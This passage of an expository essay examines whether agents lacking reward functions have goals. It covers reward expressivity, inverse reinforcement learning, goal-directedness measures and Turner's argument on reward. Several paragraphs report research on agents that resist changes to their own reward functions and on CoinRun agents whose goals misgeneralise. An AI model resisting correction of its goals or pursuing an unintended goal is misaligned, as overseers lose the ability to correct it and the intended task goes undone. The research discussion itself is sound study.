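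The two-room task becomes easy to express as a reward if the state also includes the last lever pulled. A reward of 1 for pulling the other lever then makes the two acceptable policies optimal and the other two suboptimal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds other ways to express the same kind of ordering, including reward machines, which give the reward a small memory, and temporal logic, which uses formulas such as "eventually reach A". But temporal logic cannot express another ordering that an ordinary Markov reward can.

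### A reward that fits anything

If the reward can depend on the whole history, then for every behaviour there is a reward function that fits it. This function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what it would normally do after that history, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always behaves this way earns 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which is the largest possible return. Any departure loses reward at that step that the agent can't recover later, so its actual behaviour is the only optimal one.

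Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 for each twitch the creature actually makes. Grace is presenting an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who concluded that a system is not goal-directed merely because it can be described as maximising expected utility.

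This construction shows that a matching reward always exists, but it can't predict what the agent will do. Suppose an agent pulls the left lever 1,000 times, and the lever pays a coin each time. One observer writes down "1 for each coin", and another writes down "1 for whatever the agent does". Both rewards fit all 1,000 pulls. If the experimenter then moves the coins to the right lever, the first observer expects the agent to switch levers once it has learned of the change. The second observer can't fill in the reward until the agent acts.

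To fill in the reward beforehand, the second observer would have to know how the agent responds to every possible history. That knowledge is already a complete description of the agent's policy, so multiplying it by 1 adds no information.

Glukhov makes a similar complaint about economics. He argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no reward, or even a small loss, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. An economist can save the theory by adding "calling" and "personal fulfilment" to the reward, along with the culture and institutions that shape them. Glukhov objects that it then seems impossible to identify what innovators are maximising, or how they know that they are maximising it. But an added motive, such as a sense of calling, could help explain their behaviour if an economist could measure it separately and use it to predict who starts a company.

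### Preferences that drift, remember or waver

Many preferences in simulated agents and animals change over time. These changes can violate one or more of the axioms, and some are easier to accommodate than others.

| Behaviour | Axiom it may violate | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The preference drifts | temporal γ-indifference, if one ranking has to cover every date | add the date, or whatever is drifting, to the state |
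| The preference depends on the past | temporal γ-indifference | add the relevant part of the past to the state |
| Choices reverse at random | transitivity, if each choice counts as a preference | treat some choices as errors |
| The agent can't compare two options | completeness | none, unless someone supplies the comparison |
| A need must stay above a limit on average | independence and continuity | none with a single reward |

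A PaN network may favour one of two equal signals for 100,000 rounds and then favour the other. This drift is instability, which is different from incoherence. An agent is incoherent if its preferences conflict at a single moment, for example if it prefers lever A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up where it started with less money. An agent that prefers A in January and B in June is not incoherent, as long as its preferences were consistent in each month.

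People often fall between these two cases. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. One rule that produces this reversal divides each amount by 1 + 0.2 × the delay in days. On day 0, the $110 is worth 5.19 and the $100 is worth 4.76. On day 100, the $110 is worth 91.7 and the $100 is worth 100. The person has a clear ranking on both dates but can predict that the later choice will undo the earlier plan. A constant discount rate never causes this reversal, because each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion.

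An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to resist drift in its preferences. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) analyses an agent whose reward function can change but which evaluates the future with its current one. A successor with a different reward function would score worse on the current one, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the change, although it fails to do so in some of the paper's simulations. PaN doesn't predict its own later choices, and its rules don't protect the connection that sustains its current preference. Its preference at any one time is therefore a poor guide to what it would do as a long-term planner.

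Preferences can depend on the past. After many drops of food, the hungry and thirsty mice come to want water more, and after many drops of water they want food more. If the state lists only the two spouts, this breaks the fifth axiom, as the two rooms did. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that adding context to the state can accommodate preferences that depend on it. For the mice, the state would need to include hunger and thirst and, to explain the long bouts, which need the mouse is currently pursuing.

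A dislike of risk can create the same dependence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second number, either 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first number, its total is exactly 1. An agent that scores each strategy by subtracting more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the certain total, but it must remember the first number to get it.

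These remedies are useful because the additions to the state are small, and an experimenter can often measure or change them separately. For PaN, the state would have to include the connection strength and the neurons' activity. The obvious reward would then be 1 for pulling the signal lever when the motor neuron's activity is above zero, or for pulling the other lever when it isn't. PaN always acts this way, so this reward is the trivial construction again.

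Suppose an agent choosing between two levers pulls the signal lever 85% of the time and the other lever 15% of the time. If every pull revealed a strict preference, the agent would prefer each lever to the other, and with three levers its choices could form a cycle. Calling the agent indifferent avoids the contradiction but doesn't explain why it pulls the signal lever more often.

The axioms also rule out an agent that has that mixture as its goal. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains that expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so always taking the best action is at least as good as any mixture. An agent that strictly preferred the mixture to both of the actions in it would violate the independence axiom.

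A better remedy is to assume that the agent has a fixed preference but tends to make errors. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses "soft-optimal" policies with a rationality parameter β. For a single choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its utility). When β is 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. If the two levers are worth 0.5 and 0, an agent with a β of about 3.5 picks the better one 85% of the time.

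This model matches PaN's average but not the spread of its entropies. With a fixed β, each choice is independent, so the entropy in any long stretch of choices should be about 0.61. In Li's measurements, PaN's entropies were mostly near 0 or 1. The model could reproduce this only if β or the utilities changed as the connection drifts.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object that the reward hypothesis leaves out goals that an agent can't compare. The robot with five habits may be an example, since nothing in its controller ranks them. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them, because adding a small bonus to one option settles the choice for an indifferent agent but may leave an agent that can't compare them undecided.

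*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* regards limits on needs as the more serious problem for a single reward, because enlarging the state doesn't help. For example, an animal might want as much food as possible, provided that its expected change in water isn't negative.

| Plan | Food | Change in water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |

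The animal prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. An equal mix of A and C gives an average of 0.5 food and +0.5 water, while an equal mix of B and C gives 1.5 food and no change in water. Both mixtures stay within the limit, so the animal prefers the one with B, which gives more food. This violates independence. Continuity also fails. If plan D gives 2 food and no change in water, the animal ranks D above A and A above B. But mixing D with even the smallest chance of B breaks the limit, so no such gamble is exactly as good as A.

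### Goals that shape what an agent notices

All these remedies start with a list of states and then look for a reward that fits it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) instead start with a goal and derive the states from it. They define a goal much as Bowling and colleagues do, as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same "telic" state (from the Greek for end or purpose) if the goal ranks them equally.

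Amir and colleagues give the example of someone who can walk to the park by any of six routes. If the only goal is to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee and only some routes pass a café, the routes divide into two telic states. The goal therefore determines which differences the walker needs to notice, as well as which route is better. Amir and colleagues trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects together as cups because the objects serve the same purpose.

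Amir and colleagues treat maximising reward as one goal among many. In their account, an agent learns by changing its policy so that the experiences it produces become statistically closer to those in the telic state it wants. If two levers win 80% and 20% of the time, and the goal is to average five wins in ten pulls, the agent should divide its pulls equally. An agent rewarded for each win would always pull the better lever and average eight.

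The reward theorem doesn't cover some of these goals. Suppose the agent ranks policies by how close their average number of wins is to five. A policy that always gets ten wins and one that always gets none are then equally bad, but an even gamble between them averages five wins and is ideal. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally bad options can't be better than both.

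The proposal has an advantage when preferences change, because a new goal also gives the agent new categories. Amir and colleagues apply this to experiences such as becoming a parent, after which people often report seeing the world differently. They also suggest that an agent might choose its goals partly by whether it can reach all the resulting telic states with small changes to its policy.

But the framework is mainly a set of definitions so far, and Amir and colleagues call its predictions about the brain speculative. One definition also has a technical problem. To allow for imprecise perception, they count two distributions as equal if their chances of success differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a 50% chance counts as equal to a 58% chance, and 58% counts as equal to 66%, but 50% does not count as equal to 66%. The distributions therefore can't be sorted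 into the separate groups the theory requires.

The theory also assumes that the agent has a ranking of experiences, which PaN's rules don't contain. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes the syntax of a goal representation (its form) from its semantics (its meaning). The rule "use a different lever in each room" and a reward for changing levers could have the same meaning in different forms. An agent with neither might still behave the same way.

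### How defenders of reward can answer

A defender of Sutton's claim can say that it is about goals, while most of the apparent counterexamples are about behaviour. Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence on human irrationality by saying that people can have a consistent goal and still pursue it badly. On this view, PaN's random reversals would be errors and its drift would be a change of goal, and neither would show that a goal can't be written as a reward function.

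The two-room task is no great obstacle either. The reward needs to take account of the previous lever, which one extra piece of memory can record. Bowling and colleagues also allow the designer to base the reward on observations the agent doesn't have. The agent then receives a single number, even if it couldn't have calculated that number itself.

The remaining goals break the other axioms, and here a defender can argue that the goal is at fault. Suppose the animal with the water limit accepts the even gamble between B and C, and gets B. It is now certain to lose water, so it wants A instead and abandons the plan it has just chosen. Bowling and colleagues think this reversal is much harder to defend than rejecting independence in general. The limit is also odd, because an animal dies when it actually runs out of water, whatever its average would have been. A designer can represent that with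 a "dead" state, after which there is no more reward.

This is a strong reply for agent designers. If the designer has a consistent goal and can include the relevant memory in the state, a single reward can express it. Incomparable goals remain an exception, and they aren't obviously mistakes, since a person may have no exact rate at which they would trade justice for mercy.

The reply is weaker evidence that PaN's lack of reward is only a matter of description. The theorem assumes preferences over every possible history and every gamble between histories, but an observer of PaN has only its behaviour and its rules. To infer the preferences from these, the observer must decide which choices express a preference and which are errors. The more choices the observer treats as errors, the less the behaviour supports any particular reward.

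## How can one tell whether an agent without a reward function has a goal?

Several different goals fit anything an agent does, which makes it harder to separate its preferences from its errors. The main tests for having a goal are meant to get around this problem. Some check whether assuming a goal helps to predict what the agent does, while others check whether it responds to the consequences of its actions or has a need it must meet to survive. These tests give conflicting results for PaN, and even for a thermostat.

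### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

One way to exclude the zero reward is to assume that the agent chooses better actions more often, instead of always choosing the best one. In the lever box, an agent with nothing to gain should then pull both levers equally often. If it pulls one lever 80% of the time, the reward can't be zero everywhere.

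But many other rewards still fit, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), showed. Take the box with the lamp, where pulling right in the dark turns the lamp on and pulling either lever in the light turns it off. An agent pulls right on 80% of dark rounds and uses both levers equally when the lamp is lit. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a fixed amount of randomness in its choices, these two reward functions predict exactly the same pulls:

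| Action | "Prefers the right lever" | "Wants the lamp lit" |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the dark | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Right in the dark | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Either lever in the light | −0.69 | 9.31 |

In the left-hand column, the agent simply prefers pulling right. In the other, it finds pulling right very unpleasant and does so only to light the lamp. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever value an observer assigns to each state, exactly one reward function matches. In this box, a reward function contains four numbers, one for each combination of lever and lamp state. The agent's behaviour supplies only two independent percentages, so two numbers remain free.

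Disconnecting the lamp can separate the two columns. The agent that prefers the right lever should still pull it 80% of the time in the dark, while the agent that wants the lamp lit should pull it about once in 2,000 rounds. Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward except for an added constant, but their proof assumes that the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

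### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Three combinations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

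- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this behaviour
- the trivial reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward
- the trivial reward with its sign reversed, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward

Changing the environment no longer helps, because the planner can include the agent's response to every change.

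An observer can't rely on simplicity to exclude these combinations, because they are among the simplest explanations available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A reward and planner that fit the behaviour can be run to produce it, so describing the pair can't take a much shorter program than describing the behaviour itself. The three combinations above add only a few lines to the behaviour's program.

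A sensible account of a person's goals is probably longer. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people really want has to include how much of each price is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to work this out, though they acknowledge that this part of their case is mostly qualitative.

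An observer also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If someone wants to be healthy and pursues health imperfectly, the observer can put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, and so describe the person as wanting to be ill but being very bad at achieving it. This description fits the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People already share many of these, which would explain why they often agree about what others want.

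PaN's case is unusual because Li published its rules, so nobody has to guess how it works. But the rules don't contain a reward or a planner, so even someone who knows them perfectly can't tell which combination of the two is correct, and there may be no correct one.

### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires helps predict what it does, so one need not search for a hidden goal. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and the system's construction.

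*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining a system by its goal with explaining it by its mechanism. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. For a network that plays Go, the goal is the better explanation, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat the room when it is too cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe.

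Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An object moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons. The "device" hypothesis is that its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. The "agent" hypothesis is that its goal is to reach one of the balloons and that it takes the best route there, with some rate of error. Both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of whichever one made the observed path more likely.

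The table gives the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 between the unrounded figures gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow path is also attributed to an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path that changes direction is attributed to an agent only if the hypothesis allows the goal to change. Otherwise the agent's figure is 92.1, and the path is attributed to the device. By this standard, PaN can have goals even though its preferences change.

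But the method can't determine whether PaN has a goal in the basic lever box. One hypothesis is that PaN is a device that pulls the signal lever with some fixed probability. The other is that it wants the signal and makes errors with some fixed probability. If every probability is equally likely beforehand, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so each stays at 50% however long the observer watches. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection in *Discovering Agents*, which is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a description of its goal can't be much shorter than a description of what it does.

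Other researchers doubt that such a test could separate agents from non-agents. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines when an observer can consistently treat a physical system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that the conditions for attributing beliefs are fairly weak, and recommends studying thermostats even if they lack some important part of agency. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), accepts that an observer can usually interpret the same system in many ways. It questions Orseau and colleagues' assumption that agents and non-agents form two well-defined classes.

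### Scoring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no question with a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. The observer proposes a goal, written as a utility for each outcome, and measures how much better it predicts the agent's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice among n actions,

MEG = max over β of E[ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

where p(a) is the probability that the goal gives to action a, and E is the average over the agent's actual choices. The probability is proportional to exp(β × utility), as in the soft-optimal policies described earlier, and the observer picks the β that predicts best. For a series of choices, the scores add up.

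Take the PaN setting in which networks pulled the signal lever 95.7% of the time, and propose that they want the signal. The best β makes the predicted probabilities 0.957 and 0.043, whose logarithms are −0.044 and −3.147. Their average over the networks' choices is

0.957 × (−0.044) + 0.043 × (−3.147) = −0.177

Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.52 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The maximum score for a choice between two levers is 0.69. For comparison, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19. Over ten pulls, a score of 0.52 per pull typically gives odds of about 170 to 1 for the goal over chance.

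The score has several sensible properties. Doubling every utility doesn't change it, and it is zero if the agent can't affect the outcome. It also accounts for how hard the goal is to reach. In a test on a grid with a cliff, an optimal agent's score fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more policies could reach a large target by accident.

The measure handles Li's other results less well. Networks with heavy weight noise pulled the signal lever only 5.9% of the time, yet their score for having the signal as a goal is 0.47, almost as high as that of the signal-seekers, because the measure treats reliably avoiding an outcome like reliably achieving it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges this and suggests giving a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

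The noise-free networks are a more serious problem. Each stayed on one lever, so each scores the full 0.69, including those stuck on the empty lever. With the suggested minus sign, the networks on the signal lever still get the top score, although they only stayed where they started. If the observer pools all the networks, which pulled the signal lever 51% of the time, the score is almost zero. PaN and the ε-greedy program in Li's 85% comparison also both score 0.27, even though only the program estimates how good each lever is.

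Moving the signal would show that the noise-free networks do not follow it. PaN's equations imply that a network resting on the signal lever would stay there after the signal moved, because its motor activity would fall towards zero without crossing it. If the signal moved halfway through the run, the network would pull the signal lever half the time and score zero. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* similarly suggests that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that fit only the original conditions.

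Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the score also depends on how the observer describes the goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In an ordinary maze, it would make the same run in all three cases. Similarly, PaN could be seeking the signal or, if the mirror-image argument is right, any strong input, positive or negative. A box with a negative signal would distinguish between those two descriptions, but a more detailed description of the goal is always possible.

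Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that failing to reach a goal may only show a lack of ability. They describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve given those abilities.

### Responding to consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent by its response to intervention, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

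Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but because of ice it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left with a probability of 0.30. If the experimenter changes the 90% to 10% and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that it slips 75% of the time. These changes show that the mouse chooses its direction because of where it leads.

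Under this definition, some systems are agents only when considered together with the process that created them. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat and the process that created it together count as one, because the designers would have built a different thermostat for such a heater. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning policy generally isn't an agent once training has ended, because it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the policy and its training process together are an agent.

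PaN does better because it never stops learning. When Li reversed the order of the six signals, its networks adapted, though slowly, so they can pass a test that a frozen policy trained on reward fails.

Some researchers look for the goal inside the system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, that project also trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such probing with behavioural tests. The language-model agent it studied coped well with changes that didn't affect a task's difficulty, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

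Finding an internal representation of an outcome would be good evidence that a system can aim for it. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that it can't, because a goal might depend on the whole network. In the two-neuron PaN network, the sensory neuron represents the signal the network is receiving now, and nothing represents a signal it could obtain. This is evidence that PaN doesn't plan, but its response to the reversed levers doesn't depend on planning.

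### Goals that come from needs

Another answer is that real goals come from needs, such as a bacterium's need for food, which matters to it whatever an observer thinks. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) report the argument that only living things have their own motives, because only living things need to survive. The researchers reply that a bacterium, like a computer program, just follows rules, since its state and the forces acting on it determine what it does.

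Botelho and colleagues also built a program that starts with no information about its goals. It monitors its own actions, identifies the states it seems to be working towards, and then explains each action by how it helped to reach them. They distinguish a system that only interprets its own behaviour from one that also adopts the goals it finds and adjusts its behaviour to achieve them. PaN can't do either, because it can't describe its own behaviour.

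Their reply shows that a system can follow rules and still have goals. Even so, needs have the advantage of setting a standard of success that no observer has to choose. A noise-free PaN network runs exactly as well on the empty lever as on the signal lever, and a cold room doesn't harm a thermostat. But survival can't be the source of every goal, because people sometimes knowingly die for a cause. A need is therefore strong evidence of a goal, but a system without needs may still have goals.

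### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that no test can avoid the observer's choices. They start from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which requires an agent to be separate from its surroundings, to be the source of its actions, to have goals or norms, and to adjust its behaviour in light of them. Judging each condition takes a commitment that the system itself doesn't supply, and Abel and colleagues call the four commitments together a reference frame:

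- *The boundary.* A random number generator can count as part of an agent or as part of its environment. If PaN's noise is internal, PaN starts its own exploration. If the noise is external, the environment pushes it from one lever to the other.
- *The causal variables.* Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method has this limitation.
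- *The principle for goals.* Something has to exclude the zero reward and the rock that "wants" to roll downhill.
- *The changes that count as adaptation.* If PaN's policy is its current set of connections, its policy changes when the signals move. If its policy is the whole rule that turns past signals into actions, that rule never changes and PaN never adapts.

This last case is the most worrying because it reverses the result that Kenton and colleagues' test seemed to give for PaN. A claim about an agent's goals is therefore incomplete until the observer states these commitments.

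Whether an agent has a goal can depend on the frame of reference without every frame being equally good. A car's speed also depends on the frame, but once someone has chosen the road as the frame, the speed is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by their power to predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett, but leave open which principle to use.

Predictive power is most useful as a limit on which goals an observer can attribute when the observer chooses the frame before the experiment and then changes the conditions. An observer who says that PaN seeks the largest signal, and counts changes in its connections as adaptation, has to predict that its choices will change when the signals do. That prediction could have failed, whereas the trivial reward yields no prediction in advance. How well a model fits under new conditions is a fact about the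 system, even if, as Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, a goal only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

Prediction can't remove all the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that an observer who is free to choose the planner can match any successful prediction with the opposite goal. How useful it is to attribute a goal also depends on what the observer knows. Someone with PaN's equations and a fast computer could predict its behavior without mentioning goals, while someone without them could predict most of its pulls by assuming that it seeks the signal.

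### Four systems compared

The table below applies three of the tests to four systems and distinguishes measurements from inferences. The connections count as part of the policy, so a lasting change in them is adaptation. "Noisy PaN" means the setting where 95.7% of pulls were on the signal lever, except where the table mentions larger networks.

| System | Does its choice persist? | Does a goal predict it? | Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? |
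|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes. It brings the room back to the set temperature after a draught. *(reasoning)* | Yes, but a simple reaction rule does equally well. *(reasoning)* | No, unless its design process counts as part of it. *(reasoning)* |
| Noise-free PaN | Yes. Networks stayed on one lever. *(measured)* | Yes, with the top score of 0.69 for any one network. *(calculated from measured choices)* | No. It should stay put if the signal moves away. *(reasoning)* |
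| Noisy PaN | Mostly. It returned to the signal lever again and again. *(measured)* | Yes, with a score of 0.52. *(calculated from measured choices)* | Yes, slowly, in larger networks with six levers. *(measured)* |
| Two-light robot | Yes. It switched about once per 100 pairs of lights. *(measured)* | Probably, over long stretches. Nobody has calculated a score. *(reasoning)* | Unclear. The light-swapping tests didn't change what its wheels do. *(reasoning)* |

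The tests give the most clearly conflicting results for the noise-free network. It has the most persistent choice and the highest score, but it is insensitive to consequences. Its choice lasts because nothing disturbs it, and assuming that it wants the signal predicts its pulls only while the signal stays in place. Noisy PaN is less consistent and scores lower, but is the better candidate for having a goal because its choices follow the signal when the signal moves.

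The thermostat corrects for disturbances without responding to consequences. When a draught changes the temperature, it applies its usual rule to the new temperature. The two-light robot may have been doing much the same when it turned to follow light A to a new position. In the removal tests, it mostly ignored light B after A disappeared, so "it is committed to A" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants to reach a light".

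Reversing the robot's wheels would be a better test of whether it adapts. It might learn to steer again, as Di Paolo's earlier robot sometimes did with inverted vision, or its neurons might settle into their ranges while it drove away from both lights.

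## Is reward the goal of an agent that was trained on reward?

PaN and the two-light robot learn without a reward signal, so it was hard to tell whether they had goals at all. An agent trained on reward doesn't necessarily have the goal of getting reward, although that can seem like the obvious answer. The reward function is part of the training procedure, and an agent can finish training without ever observing a reward, so we can only tell what it seeks from its later behaviour.

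### What reward does during training

A policy-gradient method is a kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy directly, without first working out the value of each action. The simplest one is called REINFORCE. For a single choice, the agent acts, collects the return G, and changes every adjustable number θ in its policy by

Δθ = α · G · ∂ ln π(a) / ∂θ

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and α is the learning rate. The last factor is a slope. It is positive if raising θ would make the action more likely and negative if raising θ would make it less likely.

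When the lever box's lamp is permanently off, the left lever pays one coin and the right lever pays nothing. The policy has one adjustable number for each lever, and the agent pulls each lever with a probability proportional to exp(that lever's number). Both numbers start at 0, so each lever has a probability of 50%. The slope for the lever the agent pulls is 1 minus that lever's probability, and the slope for the other lever is the negative of its own probability.

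Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent pulls left. The left number changes by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, and the right number by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The probability of pulling left rises from 50% to 52.5%. A payment of three coins would have raised it to 57.4%, no payment would have left it at 50%, and a fine of one coin would have lowered it to 47.5%.

The coin is only a multiplier in this calculation. The policy picks a lever using its two numbers, so it doesn't need to detect, remember or predict coins. If the designer stops the updates after a thousand pulls and empties the box, the agent will keep pulling left almost every time. A designer can include the latest reward in what the agent observes, but REINFORCE doesn't require this.

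REINFORCE can even produce preferences that don't reflect any difference in reward. If both levers pay one coin, each pull makes the agent more likely to pull the same lever again, so it can drift into pulling mostly one of them, as in Miller and colleagues' habit model. Many modern versions reduce this drift by subtracting the expected return from G. A separate component, the critic, estimates the expected return, and the policy is then called the actor.

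G has the same role here as the third factor in the rules that Gerstner and colleagues reviewed. But in a large network, the slope for one connection depends on the connections between it and the output, so the update is not local.

### Turner's argument

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. The definition depends only on what the agent chooses, so it can apply to an agent with no internal representation of reward. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world.

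In his main example, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens tendencies such as grabbing rubbish that appears in the middle of the robot's view. Suppose the robot later discovers what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its history has made that outcome attractive, because its training strengthened responses to rubbish. (Turner first wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.)

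One objection is that some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world. An algorithm guaranteed to find the highest reward would send a person across the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

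Another objection is that training keeps whatever earns reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching the one red object in a room, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours reward.

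He also argues that a robot that already cares about tidy rooms has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would gradually replace that concern with another. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* described the same incentive. Only a robot that can plan ahead and understands how its own training works would have this incentive.

The argument refutes the idea that reward is by definition a trained agent's goal. It is less secure as a prediction, because it depends on which tendencies the agent already has when it receives the reward. Turner accepts that if an agent already acts for the sake of reward, training will strengthen that motive. He also guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He says he doesn't know whether pleasure is the brain's reward, but if it is, those people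 are making the choice that defines a reward optimizer.

The disagreement arises partly because "reward" can mean either a signal that drives learning or something an agent tries to achieve. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people, since it should be simple enough to match an innate learning signal but also be something a person tries to achieve. Reward, as the multiplier in REINFORCE, drives learning whether or not the agent tries to achieve it. This is compatible with Sutton's claim, because a designer can describe a goal perfectly as a reward and still train an agent that pursues a different one.

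### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments with video games had already produced agents of this kind. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents observed only the pixels on the screen.

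The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward.

To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of "agent" and "device" explanations on paths through a small grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was more than 99.9% for one that went efficiently to the goal's old location, but only about 7% for one that got stuck when the starting point moved.

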